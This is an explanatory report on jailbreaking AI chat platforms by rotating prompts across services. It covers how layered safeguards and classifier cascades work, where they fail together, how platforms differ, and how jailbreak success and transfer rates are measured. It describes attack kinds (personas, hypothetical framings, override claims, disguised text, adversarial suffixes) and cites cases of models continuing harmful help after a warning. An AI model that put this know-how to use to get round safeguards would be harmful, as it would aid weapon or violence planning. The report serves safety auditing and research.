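# Rotating jailbreak prompts across AI chat platforms, and whether layered defences fail together

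## How a chat service refuses a request, and what prompt rotation is

Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok pass what a user types to a large language model, a neural network that writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their developers forbid certain replies, such as instructions for chemical or biological weapons and help with breaking into computer systems. A refusal may come from the model, which has learned to decline, or from other software that the developer runs around it. Each of these safeguards is a layer, and the layers together form the stack. The platform is the whole service, made up of the model, its standing instructions, filters, account rules and interface.

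A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. In prompt rotation, a user whose request is refused on one platform rewords it to suit another platform's model, tries it there, and repeats this until a service complies. How well this works depends on how each platform refuses requests, so this section follows one forbidden request through a single platform.

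### From the prompt to the answer

When a user asks a chat service how to produce a nerve agent, the model receives the request together with a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, for instance about topics to avoid. Developers train their models to rank the system prompt above anything the user writes. An operator can change it without retraining the model, which is convenient but also risky. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech* recounts that in 2025 somebody apparently added an instruction to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims, and Grok produced antisemitic answers. According to the same article, the US General Services Administration tests models without a system prompt, with one, and with a deliberately negative one. A system prompt only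 makes some answers more or less likely and does not block any by itself. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, describes the effect of such safety instructions as highly sensitive to exact wording.

The request next goes to the input classifier, a separate model that scores how likely the prompt is to break the developer's policy. The service blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) gives Llama Guard, a moderation model, as an example of a control that sits outside the guarded model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its classifiers on artificial examples that follow a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. The rules permit help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks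 more harmless questions (over-refusal). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. An input classifier has no access to the answer, so if the user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces, the prompt may not look forbidden until the model has put them together.

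If the prompt gets through, the model itself may still decline, because refusal training has adjusted its weights to make it turn down certain requests. This layer works from the whole conversation, including the system prompt, and has more options than a filter, since the model can decline outright or answer only the harmless part of a question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the company's current flagship model, reports jailbreak tests run with the production safeguards switched off, and cautions that they measure only this layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the cyberattack requests in the company's jailbreak evaluations, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The choice of prompts can explain part of such a gap. OpenAI notes that attackers had designed the prompts in a similar test in the system card to beat earlier models,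 which lowers those models' scores.

An activation probe can read the model's internal state while the model works. At every token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. In training their probe, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole conversation to be flagged as harmful. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation, and the developer can run it on all traffic. A high score can stop the answer or, in Anthropic's present design, send the exchange to a larger and slower classifier.

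The output classifier checks the answer, and it can do this while the model is still writing, so that the service can cut the text short. But a classifier that sees only the answer is easy to mislead with coded or figurative language, so Anthropic's researchers built an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the answer together with the prompt, batch by batch, as the model writes. Red-teamers (people who attack a system on the developer's behalf) found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against it, about half the rate for the older pair of separate input and output classifiers (13 in 695,000). Two cases are weak evidence, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude, though Cunningham and colleagues think that difference is minor.

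Account review comes last, usually after the user has received the answer. The company looks across conversations for patterns that no single message shows, and it can restrict or suspend the account. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it rates as higher risk, so a review can affect later requests, but it cannot take back an answer already given. In the GAO's covert tests of four platforms in spring 2026, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

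### What testers count as a success

The word "jailbreak" has a narrow and a wide sense. OpenAI's system card uses it for prompts that aim to get around the model's refusal training. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, uses it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) for any technique that gets past a developer's safeguards, including filters and monitors. A prompt that gets the model to comply but triggers the output classifier is therefore a jailbreak only in the narrow sense. An auditor who relies on a developer's figures needs to know which sense the developer used.

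A single harmful answer seldom helps with a task that needs many. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests with most of the frontier laboratories, Davies separates one-off lapses from universal jailbreaks, which he likens to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, but research groups define "most" differently. Cunningham and colleagues require success on a majority of the target questions, while Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report, require success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. Counts of universal jailbreaks from different groups are therefore hard to compare.

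The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. Hong and colleagues show that it depends on the target model, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge who decides what counts as a success, as well as the attack. A low rate can mean that the model failed to understand a disguised request and produced nothing useful, rather than that its safeguards worked. Timm and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only when three automated graders all judged it successful. When they checked the graders against human labels on 600 attempts, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. The number of attempts also matters. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model passes only if it withstands all *n* of the attacker's attempts, so the same model scores worse as *n* grows.

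An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) built one that optimises its prompts against the particular safeguard it faces. OpenAI's multi-turn attackers have less information. They probe the model and change their approach based on its replies. Someone who moves between commercial services has much the same information, mainly from refusals. Timm and colleagues left out every method that searches against a live target because of the expense, though they acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their results therefore describe resistance to attacks whose form is fixed in advance.

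### What prompt rotation combines

Prompt rotation covers reusing one prompt on several models, rewording it for each model, and taking the request to a service with weaker defences. A test that combines these activities into one result can't show how much each contributed.

Sending the same prompt, word for word, to several models measures transfer, which is whether an attack developed on one model succeeds on another. A failure on the second model proves little. Timm and colleagues expect widely known prompts to do badly when copied verbatim, because providers patch the exact wording. They rebuilt most of the published techniques in a new form for their tests because they think the underlying mechanism is what transfers.

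Rewording means changing the prompt while keeping the request and the platform the same. The outcome depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and it indicates how long one platform's defences hold against someone who keeps adjusting the prompt. It doesn't show whether two models share a weakness, because the attacker may have got past each one with a different prompt.

A user whose request is refused can take it to another service without any skill at writing prompts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put scenarios of planned violence to ten chatbots in November and December 2025. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%, as Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused in more than half of cases, according to ASIS International,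 an association of security professionals. The success of this kind of switching reflects how much developers differ in policy and effort, and they can differ widely even if no two models share a weakness.

A prompt may work on platform A and fail on platform B. If a reworded version then works on B, the original wording did not transfer, though the mechanism may have. If nothing works on B and the user goes back to A for the answer, the rotation has succeeded without any transfer.

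### Many layers on one platform, one weak platform among many

Developers stack safeguards because every safeguard has gaps. Safety engineers call this principle defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is like a slice with holes, which the next slice usually covers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of safeguards for openly released models, calls the principle ubiquitous in safety engineering and cites Reason (1990). Timm and colleagues recommend it to AI developers and compare a well-built stack to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails.

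The argument for layered defences assumes that the layers miss different attacks, though people who use it seldom say so. If all the layers miss the same attacks, five stop no more than one. The aircraft comparison makes this assumption look safer than it is. Even when nobody is trying to bring the plane down, its engines can fail together if they draw on the same contaminated fuel. An attacker can also search for weaknesses that the layers share.

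Alotaibi and Ahmed find that research on language models bases the premise on how different the mechanisms look, and that no earlier work had measured it for any pair of safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". Some evidence supports the premise. Anthropic reports that its probe and its external classifier each catch things the other misses, and Cunningham and colleagues' analysis of a fixed set of jailbreak data suggests that the two together can do better than either alone. However, the developer was testing its own system, without an attacker who adapts. A better joint score also does not show how often both layers miss the same attack, which the formula for joint failure requires. Even if the layers' failures overlap, the second layer helps whenever it stops something the first lets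 through.

Where the premise holds, layers give the defender a real advantage inside one platform, because the attacker has to get the same request past every layer. Connecting the layers in a cascade can undo this advantage. In a cascade, the larger classifier examines only what a first stage that uses less compute has flagged, about 10% of traffic in one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A request that gets past the first stage never reaches the second, so the attacker needs to beat only one of the two, and the cascade is closer to one layer than to two. The designers therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal test data. They could do this because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

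An attacker who can switch platforms needs only one that complies, however many others refuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that overall security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models an attacker can reach. Adding a layer of defence makes a developer's own platform harder to break but does not stop the attacker from using a competitor's.

The open platform still has to run a model that is good enough to help, and some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one evasion technique and to 32.3% under another. Attempts also leave traces. FAR.AI describes a race that ends when the attacker finds a vulnerable model, gives up, or is active enough for security staff to notice. But if a user spreads the attempts over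 several services, each service has a record of only some of them.

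## Why the same refusal is built differently in different models

Developers can differ in what they refuse, how they train the model, where they put filters and what the user receives when a filter is triggered. A user who takes a refused request to another developer's platform therefore faces a different policy, a differently trained model and different filters. A rewording that gets past one platform's trained refusal may have no effect on another's classifier.

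### What the policy forbids, and for whom

Developers rarely forbid a whole topic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released in September, describes a narrow restriction within computer security. Any user can have Fable 5.1 search source code for security flaws, but Anthropic's filters block the same search in compiled binaries, which are programs already translated into machine code. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search a binary, but its filters block them as well.

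Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses (which could serve attack or defence) and benign uses. It blocks the first two for the general public. The general rule is to block work whose skills help attackers more than defenders.

OpenAI also varies its policy with the user's age. For people the company knows or predicts to be under 18, GPT-6 Astra applies stricter limits on sexual content, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and OpenAI trains it not to engage in romantic role-play with them. OpenAI also trains Astra to follow a stricter refusal policy for high-risk accounts, which covers a wider range of dual-use requests. Two people can therefore send Astra the same prompt and get different answers without either of them having jailbroken it. Anthropic restricts its consumer app to adults and requires business customers who serve minors to add their own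 safeguards.

These differences cause trouble for any test that applies one list of forbidden topics to every platform. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of harmful requests spread over several messages. About a quarter of its prompts ask for medical, legal, financial or technical advice that the benchmark classes as high-risk, and its examples of unsafe medical guidance include health consultation. But OpenAI scores Astra on how well it answers health questions, so an answer that counts as a successful attack in the benchmark may be one the developer wants the model to give.

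### How a model learns to decline

The oldest common training method uses human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher with this predictor. If raters prefer refusals when somebody asks for a weapon recipe, the chat model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Anthropic hires crowd workers to choose between answers in this way, evaluate safety and attack its models. The chat model's training depends on which prompts the raters saw, so two developers with the same written policy can end up with models that refuse differently.

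Training against written principles replaces part of that human judgement with a text. In constitutional AI, as Anthropic researchers described it in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and a model also takes over some of the work of comparing answers. The developer can then change what the model learns by editing the principles. Anthropic trains Fable 5.1 with the aim of giving it the values in Claude's constitution, which is separate from the rules its classifiers learn from. How Anthropic does this is mostly unknown. The card's passage on the training process covers this stage in one sentence, and *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training methods among the things Anthropic has not disclosed about Fable 5, the previous version.

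OpenAI puts more weight on reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train its models to produce a chain of thought before they answer, so they can first compare the request with the company's policy. According to OpenAI, this helps its models follow specific policies and better resist attempts to get around them. But a model that considers the purpose of a request also has to work with whatever purpose the user claims. Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers in the app and the developer interface, and Anthropic's reviewers found it slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona after the user had presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

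A model can also learn to give only the harmless part of an answer. OpenAI calls this a safe completion, and the company now scores Astra mainly on whether its reply and any actions stay within policy, rather than on whether it refused. Anthropic describes the same behaviour in its tests on influence operations, where the model helped write messages for a social-media campaign but declined to produce the coordinated posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

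Partial answers are more useful than flat refusals but harder to get right. On questions about illegal drugs, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical detail, often to make drug use less dangerous. Anthropic used deliberately strict grading and marked many of these replies as harmful even though they discouraged use. These replies account for most of the gap of almost two percentage points between Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests sent without a system prompt.

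Some developers also train on attacks. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreak prompts, and it trains its chat models to withstand them. A model could learn only to recognise the style of the attackers it trained against. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra's high refusal rates on those tests suggest that the training carries over to at least one unfamiliar attacker. Developers who train against different attackers probably leave different gaps in their models' defences, although OpenAI's tests cover only its own models.

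Refusal training also affects what a capability test measures. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, and the model scored 63.33%. When the company counted every refusal and safe completion as correct, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. OpenAI treats the adjusted score as an upper bound, since nobody knows how many of the 16 the model could have answered. A tester who sees a poor answer on a dangerous subject likewise can't be sure whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it.

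### Filters and what sets them off

Filters differ in what they look for and where they run. In the cascade that Anthropic uses for cyber requests to Fable 5.1, the probe flags everything related to cybersecurity, so a lot of ordinary security work also reaches the second classifier. The service then blocks or allows the exchange based on both results.

To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its policy and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most. It also added attacks from its own automated red-teamers. It weighted the data towards tasks in which the model acts over many steps, because it thinks widespread abuse would come through those. Another developer might expect most abuse to come through short questions and collect different data, so two classifiers built for the same purpose could miss different attacks.

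According to *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers on Fable 5 cover computer security, biology, chemistry, cutting-edge AI development, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that a very broad, at times comically broad, range of biology questions set off the safeguards. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

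OpenAI combines trained refusals with system-level classifiers and offline detection, which looks for abuse after the fact. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. Another safeguard, called safety context, gathers warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI designed it for cases such as self-harm and planned violence, where often no single message reveals the danger. If a tester uses a new account for every prompt, this safeguard has no earlier conversations to draw on, and the tester may get answers that a long-standing user would not.

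### Blocking, rewriting or handing over

On most interfaces, Anthropic sends requests flagged by Fable 5.1's classifiers to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of blocking them. The user often still gets a reply, though a somewhat worse one, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if the request were blocked. The classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company considers Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and does not report separate results for it.

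The handover complicates testing because a harmful answer in a Fable 5.1 session may have been written by Opus 4.8. In that case, the filter diverted the request from the stronger model, and the attack then beat Opus 4.8's refusal training. An auditor who records only "Fable 5.1" will then attribute the weakness to the wrong model.

A service can also rewrite each prompt in plain wording, in the hope of removing whatever disguises a harmful request. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested this on two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by having each model paraphrase every prompt before answering it. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. With only 20 prompts per model, that rise amounts to two extra successes and could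 easily be chance. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a defence which works on one model will work on another.

On the same prompts, a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests in any disguise cut Mistral-7B's rate to 10% and Llama-3.1-8B's to 5%, a drop of 40 percentage points for each. It may also have led the models to refuse many harmless requests, which the study did not measure. A keyword filter cut the rates less, to 35% and 25%, and a filter that looked for unusual characters did not reduce them at all. Niloy and Rahaman call all these figures provisional because they come from a simple rule-based judge that later turned out to have serious faults.

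### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic relaxes some of the safeguards around it and limits direct access to vetted people and organisations. Life scientists can apply through one verification programme, and Anthropic plans to open the model to security professionals through another. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Every business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Claude Security, so many more customers can use the less restricted model, though only for that purpose.

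The arrangement lets Anthropic sell one model to people with very different needs. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. But vaccine researchers and security engineers need answers on subjects that the public filters block. Anthropic admits that Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless work. They interrupt defensive coding less often than Fable 5's filters did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills.

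Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives testers a rare chance to separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. Both have the same refusal training, so if a prompt fails on Fable 5.1 but succeeds on Mythos 5.1 under the same system prompt and settings, the filters made the difference. However, the product names alone do not show which safeguards were on. In its capability tests, Anthropic uses "Mythos 5.1" for the model with no safeguards, whereas vetted customers get a version with relaxed safeguards. In its tests of harmful requests, neither name implies that the production filters were running.

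### Tokens, chat format and interface

Some differences begin with the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Each developer's tokeniser has its own fixed vocabulary. Most tokenisers represent a common English word as one token, but they may split a misspelt word, or a word in a less common script, into different fragments. A disguised request therefore reaches two models as different sequences of numbers, and one model may recognise the forbidden subject while the other does not.

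Chat models also use a particular layout, in which special markers separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies. Developers do most refusal training in that layout. A hosted service adds the markers itself and can stop users from tampering with them. Someone who runs an open-weight model can change or omit the layout, and the model then receives text unlike the text used in its refusal training.

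The consumer app and the developer interface (API) of one company can differ as much as two companies do. The company writes the system prompt for its app, while API customers write their own or leave it empty. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them without a system prompt and 99.53% with a near-final version of the claude.ai app's system prompt, which reduced the share of harmful responses to less than a tenth of what it had been. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from zero to 0.34%.

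A model's safety ranking can also depend on the interface. Among the five Claude models that Anthropic compared on the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of harmless responses, but in the app it came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best. In longer conversations about child safety, it behaved appropriately 84% of the time on the API and 100% of the time in the app. Anthropic ran all these tests without its production filters, so the differences come from the system prompt. The company encourages API customers to write their own safety instructions, but customers who write none get the weaker behaviour.

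A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over everything outside the model. The person running it chooses the system prompt, decides whether to add a classifier and can retrain the model. The developer has no account to suspend and no logs to read. Hosted services can require both accounts and logging. For example, Fable 5 users must agree to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, as thezvi notes.

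The table compares these choices. "Undisclosed" marks details a developer has not published, and "not checked" marks details not examined for this comparison.

| Developer and model | Rules that depend on the user | Training for refusals | Filters | After a filter fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Stricter for under-18s and for accounts flagged as high-risk | Reasoning over policies, safe completions, training on generated attacks | System-level classifiers, including some that read activations; offline detection | Not checked |
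| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fewer restrictions for vetted users | Crowd-worker preferences and a constitution; detailed method undisclosed | For cyber: probe on all traffic, then a language-model classifier | On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.1 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (open weights, run locally) | Set by the operator | Not checked | None unless the operator adds them | Up to the operator |
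| Google, Gemini | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI, Grok | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### How refusals differ in practice

Differences in design should show up in how models refuse, and Song and colleagues looked for this in five models. Their benchmark has 10,389 conversations of two to six user messages, built around 2,665 distinct harmful aims. To produce the conversations, they trained small open-weight models to write attacks, tried the attacks on other open-weight models, kept the ones that worked and repeated the process. The prompts are therefore far more effective than ordinary users' prompts. Two automated judges scored the five models' answers.

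| Model | Refusal pattern | Success rate, first judge (Llama Guard) | Success rate, second judge (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Sometimes switches language or mixes disclaimers with harmful content | 83.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rarely refuses; continues after a warning | 81.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rarely refuses; continues after a warning | 74.8% | 80.4% |
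| Llama-3.1-8B | Short, direct refusals | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Structured explanations of why it will not answer | 67.7% | 69.6% |

Song and colleagues suggest that these styles help explain where each model fails. They think Gemini's explanations keep the conversation safe from one message to the next, while Llama's curt refusals end it early. Models that keep talking after a warning give the user something to build on. In the Qwen3 example, the model declines to write a persona for a political campaign and then supplies a "hypothetical" one.

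The two judges disagree too much for either one's results to be conclusive. In a sample checked by people, Llama Guard agreed with the human verdict on 77.2% of the DeepSeek answers, while the GPT judge agreed on only 13.4%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the GPT judge agreed on 91.3% and Llama Guard on 79.2%. Using the more reliable judge for each model, attack success rates are 80% to 83% for the three models that mix, hedge or carry on, and 68% to 70% for Llama and Gemini, which refuse more firmly. That fits the explanation but supports it only weakly. Song and colleagues did not count how often each refusal pattern occurred, and they give only one example of each. The messages were also written in advance and sent however firmly the model refused, so a curt refusal could not end a conversation.

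The five models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. When Song and colleagues tried 880 newer prompts on GPT-5, a larger model from 2025, Llama Guard classified 32.4% of the attempts as successful. So the refusal styles of GPT-4.1-mini are a poor guide to those of OpenAI's current models.

Niloy and Rahaman compared seven open-weight models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They ran the models on their own equipment, so the results reflect trained refusals without a platform's defences. Each model received the same 250 prompts, divided equally among five kinds of attack: direct requests, personas, hypothetical settings, claims to override the rules, and text altered to hide its meaning. Another model classified each answer as harmful, partly harmful, refused or confused, and answers in the first two categories counted as successful attacks.

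By this measure Mistral-7B failed on 62% of the prompts and the other six models on between 17.2% and 30.8%. The gap between models depended heavily on the kind of attack. Four models gave no harmful answer to any direct request, whereas Mistral-7B gave one to 46% of them. Prompts with hypothetical settings succeeded on 94% of attempts against Mistral-7B and 18% against Llama-3-8B. Disguised text worked about equally well on all seven models, succeeding on 56% to 72% of attempts, even though the models come from different developers. But only 7.1% of the answers to disguised prompts were clearly harmful, and most of the others that counted as successes contained heavy caveats or incomplete information.

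Model size did not explain the ranking. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, resisted attacks better than Mistral-7B, which has more than twice as many parameters, but worse than the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Across the seven models, the correlation between size and attack success rate was −0.64. This suggests that larger models resist better, but with so few models the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Differences in training are the obvious alternative explanation, though the experiment was not designed to isolate them.

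A scoring error in the study made Llama-3.1-8B appear to refuse far less often than its predecessor, Llama-3-8B. The rule-based judge counted an answer as a successful jailbreak unless it was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase. Under that judge, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 40.8% of prompts and Llama-3-8B on 16.8%. But the judge's phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones. At least 49 of its 102 apparent failures were refusals. Under the model-based judge, the failure rates were 18.4% and 17.2%, a difference well within chance.

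The better judge, Phi-4-14B, was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own answers, and it saw only the first 500 characters of each response. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and in a first check a non-expert found much less harm than the judge had. The large gap between Mistral-7B and the rest may well remain under a stricter count, since Mistral-7B also had the highest share of answers rated clearly harmful (8.8%, against 2.8% for the next model). The order of the other six is much less certain.

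### What to record before testing a platform

An auditor should start with the exact model version, the date and the interface, because developers change safeguards without changing the model's name, and an undated result may describe a platform that has since changed. After the first edition of its Fable 5 system card, Anthropic changed the safeguard against using the model to develop frontier AI, so that it now passes requests to an Opus model. OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

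The record should also include the full system prompt, or a note that there was none, and any tools the model could use. If the developer keeps the system prompt secret, the auditor can at least note the app and release. The record should also cover the account's stated age, verification status, earlier warnings and conversation history, since these can all affect whether the model refuses.

The auditor also needs to know which filters were active, what the user sees when one is triggered, and whether the service reveals that another model has taken over. If a platform hands requests to another model, the auditor should label each answer with the model that wrote it. If the service doesn't show which model that was, the auditor can report a result for the platform but not for the model.

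A test record should also include the sampling settings and the number of attempts, because chat models choose their words partly at random. Niloy and Rahaman ran each prompt once without fixing the random seed and did not note the version of the serving software, so their tests cannot be repeated exactly. In Song and colleagues' tests, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate against the DeepSeek model from 26.6% to 77.9%, as scored by the GPT judge.

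Finally, the auditor should save the developer's written policy as of the test date, decide in advance how to score partial answers, and keep every response in full. With the full text, a second judge can later find an error such as the curly apostrophes, even if the platform has changed.

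## How far an attack on one model carries over to another

To measure how well jailbreaks transfer between models, researchers develop them on a source model, send the same prompts to a target model, and count how many obtain the harmful answer. Published transfer rates range from almost zero to about 90%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers choose different source models, attacks and graders.

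### What goes into a transfer rate

In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define an attack's transfer rate, η, as the share of prompts sent to the target model that succeed. They divide this by α, the attack's success rate on the source model, to get the transfer ratio, γ. A ratio close to 1 means the attack works about as well on the target as on the source.

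Other groups count transfers differently. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt only if it succeeds on both models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) restricts some of its tests to prompts that work well on the source. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, 60 succeed on the source, 30 on the target and 24 on both. The first method gives a transfer rate of 30% and a ratio of 0.5 (30 to 60). Cai and colleagues' method gives 24%, and Angell and colleagues' gives 40% (24 out of 60).

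How well a prompt transfers depends partly on the model it was developed on, because a prompt that overcomes strong refusal training may easily overcome another model's weaker training. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied nonsense strings that attackers add to the end of a harmful request. Strings developed on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, which has weaker safety training, than strings developed on Qwen did on Llama. Cai and colleagues tested prompts about violence on two very small models. Prompts developed on Llama-3-70B or Phi-3-medium transferred 70% to 90% of the time, while similar prompts developed on Qwen1.5-72B often transferred less than 20% of the time.

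Transfer ratios can be misleading when the source model is hard to attack. Xu and colleagues found average ratios above 1 for three of the 13 attacks they tested, and they think this happens when the source is better defended than the target. The attack with the highest average ratio, 2.62, had a transfer rate of only 11.4%. It had succeeded on 2.5% of direct attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four source models. Dividing 11.4% by 2.5% gives about 4.6, so one well-defended source can pull the average far above 1 even when the attack seldom works.

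Graders can also distort the figure. Angell and colleagues found that weaker graders often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a jailbreak, even when it contains nothing harmful, and so overestimate transfer. They used a grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it is. Ball and colleagues checked their own grader against human judgements and found 98.65% agreement. Such checks matter because the two judges in Song and colleagues' tests differed by more than 50 percentage points on one model.

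The number of attempts per prompt also affects the measured success rate. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to every prompt and counted the prompt as successful on the target if the best answer scored at least 0.5. If a prompt works one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of being counted as successful. This is a sensible measure of what a persistent user could obtain, but it isn't comparable with a rate based on single attempts.

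### Transfer rates for particular models

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, provide one of the broader comparisons across developers. They optimised the numerical form of each generated attack prompt inside Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, converted the results back into text, and sent the text to other models without optimising it further for them. They describe the conversion as specific to each target, so the wording may have differed between models.

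They ran one search for attacks that were both effective and stable on the source model, and another for attacks where a small change would have a large effect. The transfer column below averages the results of the two searches. For the open-weight models, the table also gives the success rate of the starting prompts and the rate Wu and colleagues reached by optimising on the target itself.

| Target | Starting prompts | Transferred from Qwen2.5-14B | Optimised on the target |
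|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 29.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 36.2% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% | 52.8% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 24.1% | 44.4% | 42.5% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

Yi-6B and Qwen3.5-9B have much higher rates in the transfer column than the other open-weight models, but they already answered about a third of the prompts before any optimisation. Optimising on Qwen2.5-14B added between 20 and 28 percentage points on all six open-weight targets, so most of the difference between those targets comes from how readily each model answered this kind of prompt to begin with. Readers can't see this when a transfer rate is published without a starting rate.

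Attacks did not always carry over well within a model family either. Qwen2.5-7B is a smaller model from the same family as the source model, but attacks carried over to it slightly less often than to Gemma or Mistral, and far less often than to Yi.

The three hosted models had the lowest rates. Wu and colleagues suggest that filters, model size and differences in alignment training could each contribute, but their experiment does not separate these causes. Newer models have superseded all three, so the figures are a poor guide to an attacker's likely success on these platforms today.

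Xu and colleagues measured transfer separately for each type of attack. They developed prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then tried them on three open-weight models: Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They averaged the results across models, so their transfer figures cannot be used to rank model families. Several of these models are also outdated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older than the Claude model in the table above, and Qwen3.5 has replaced Qwen3.

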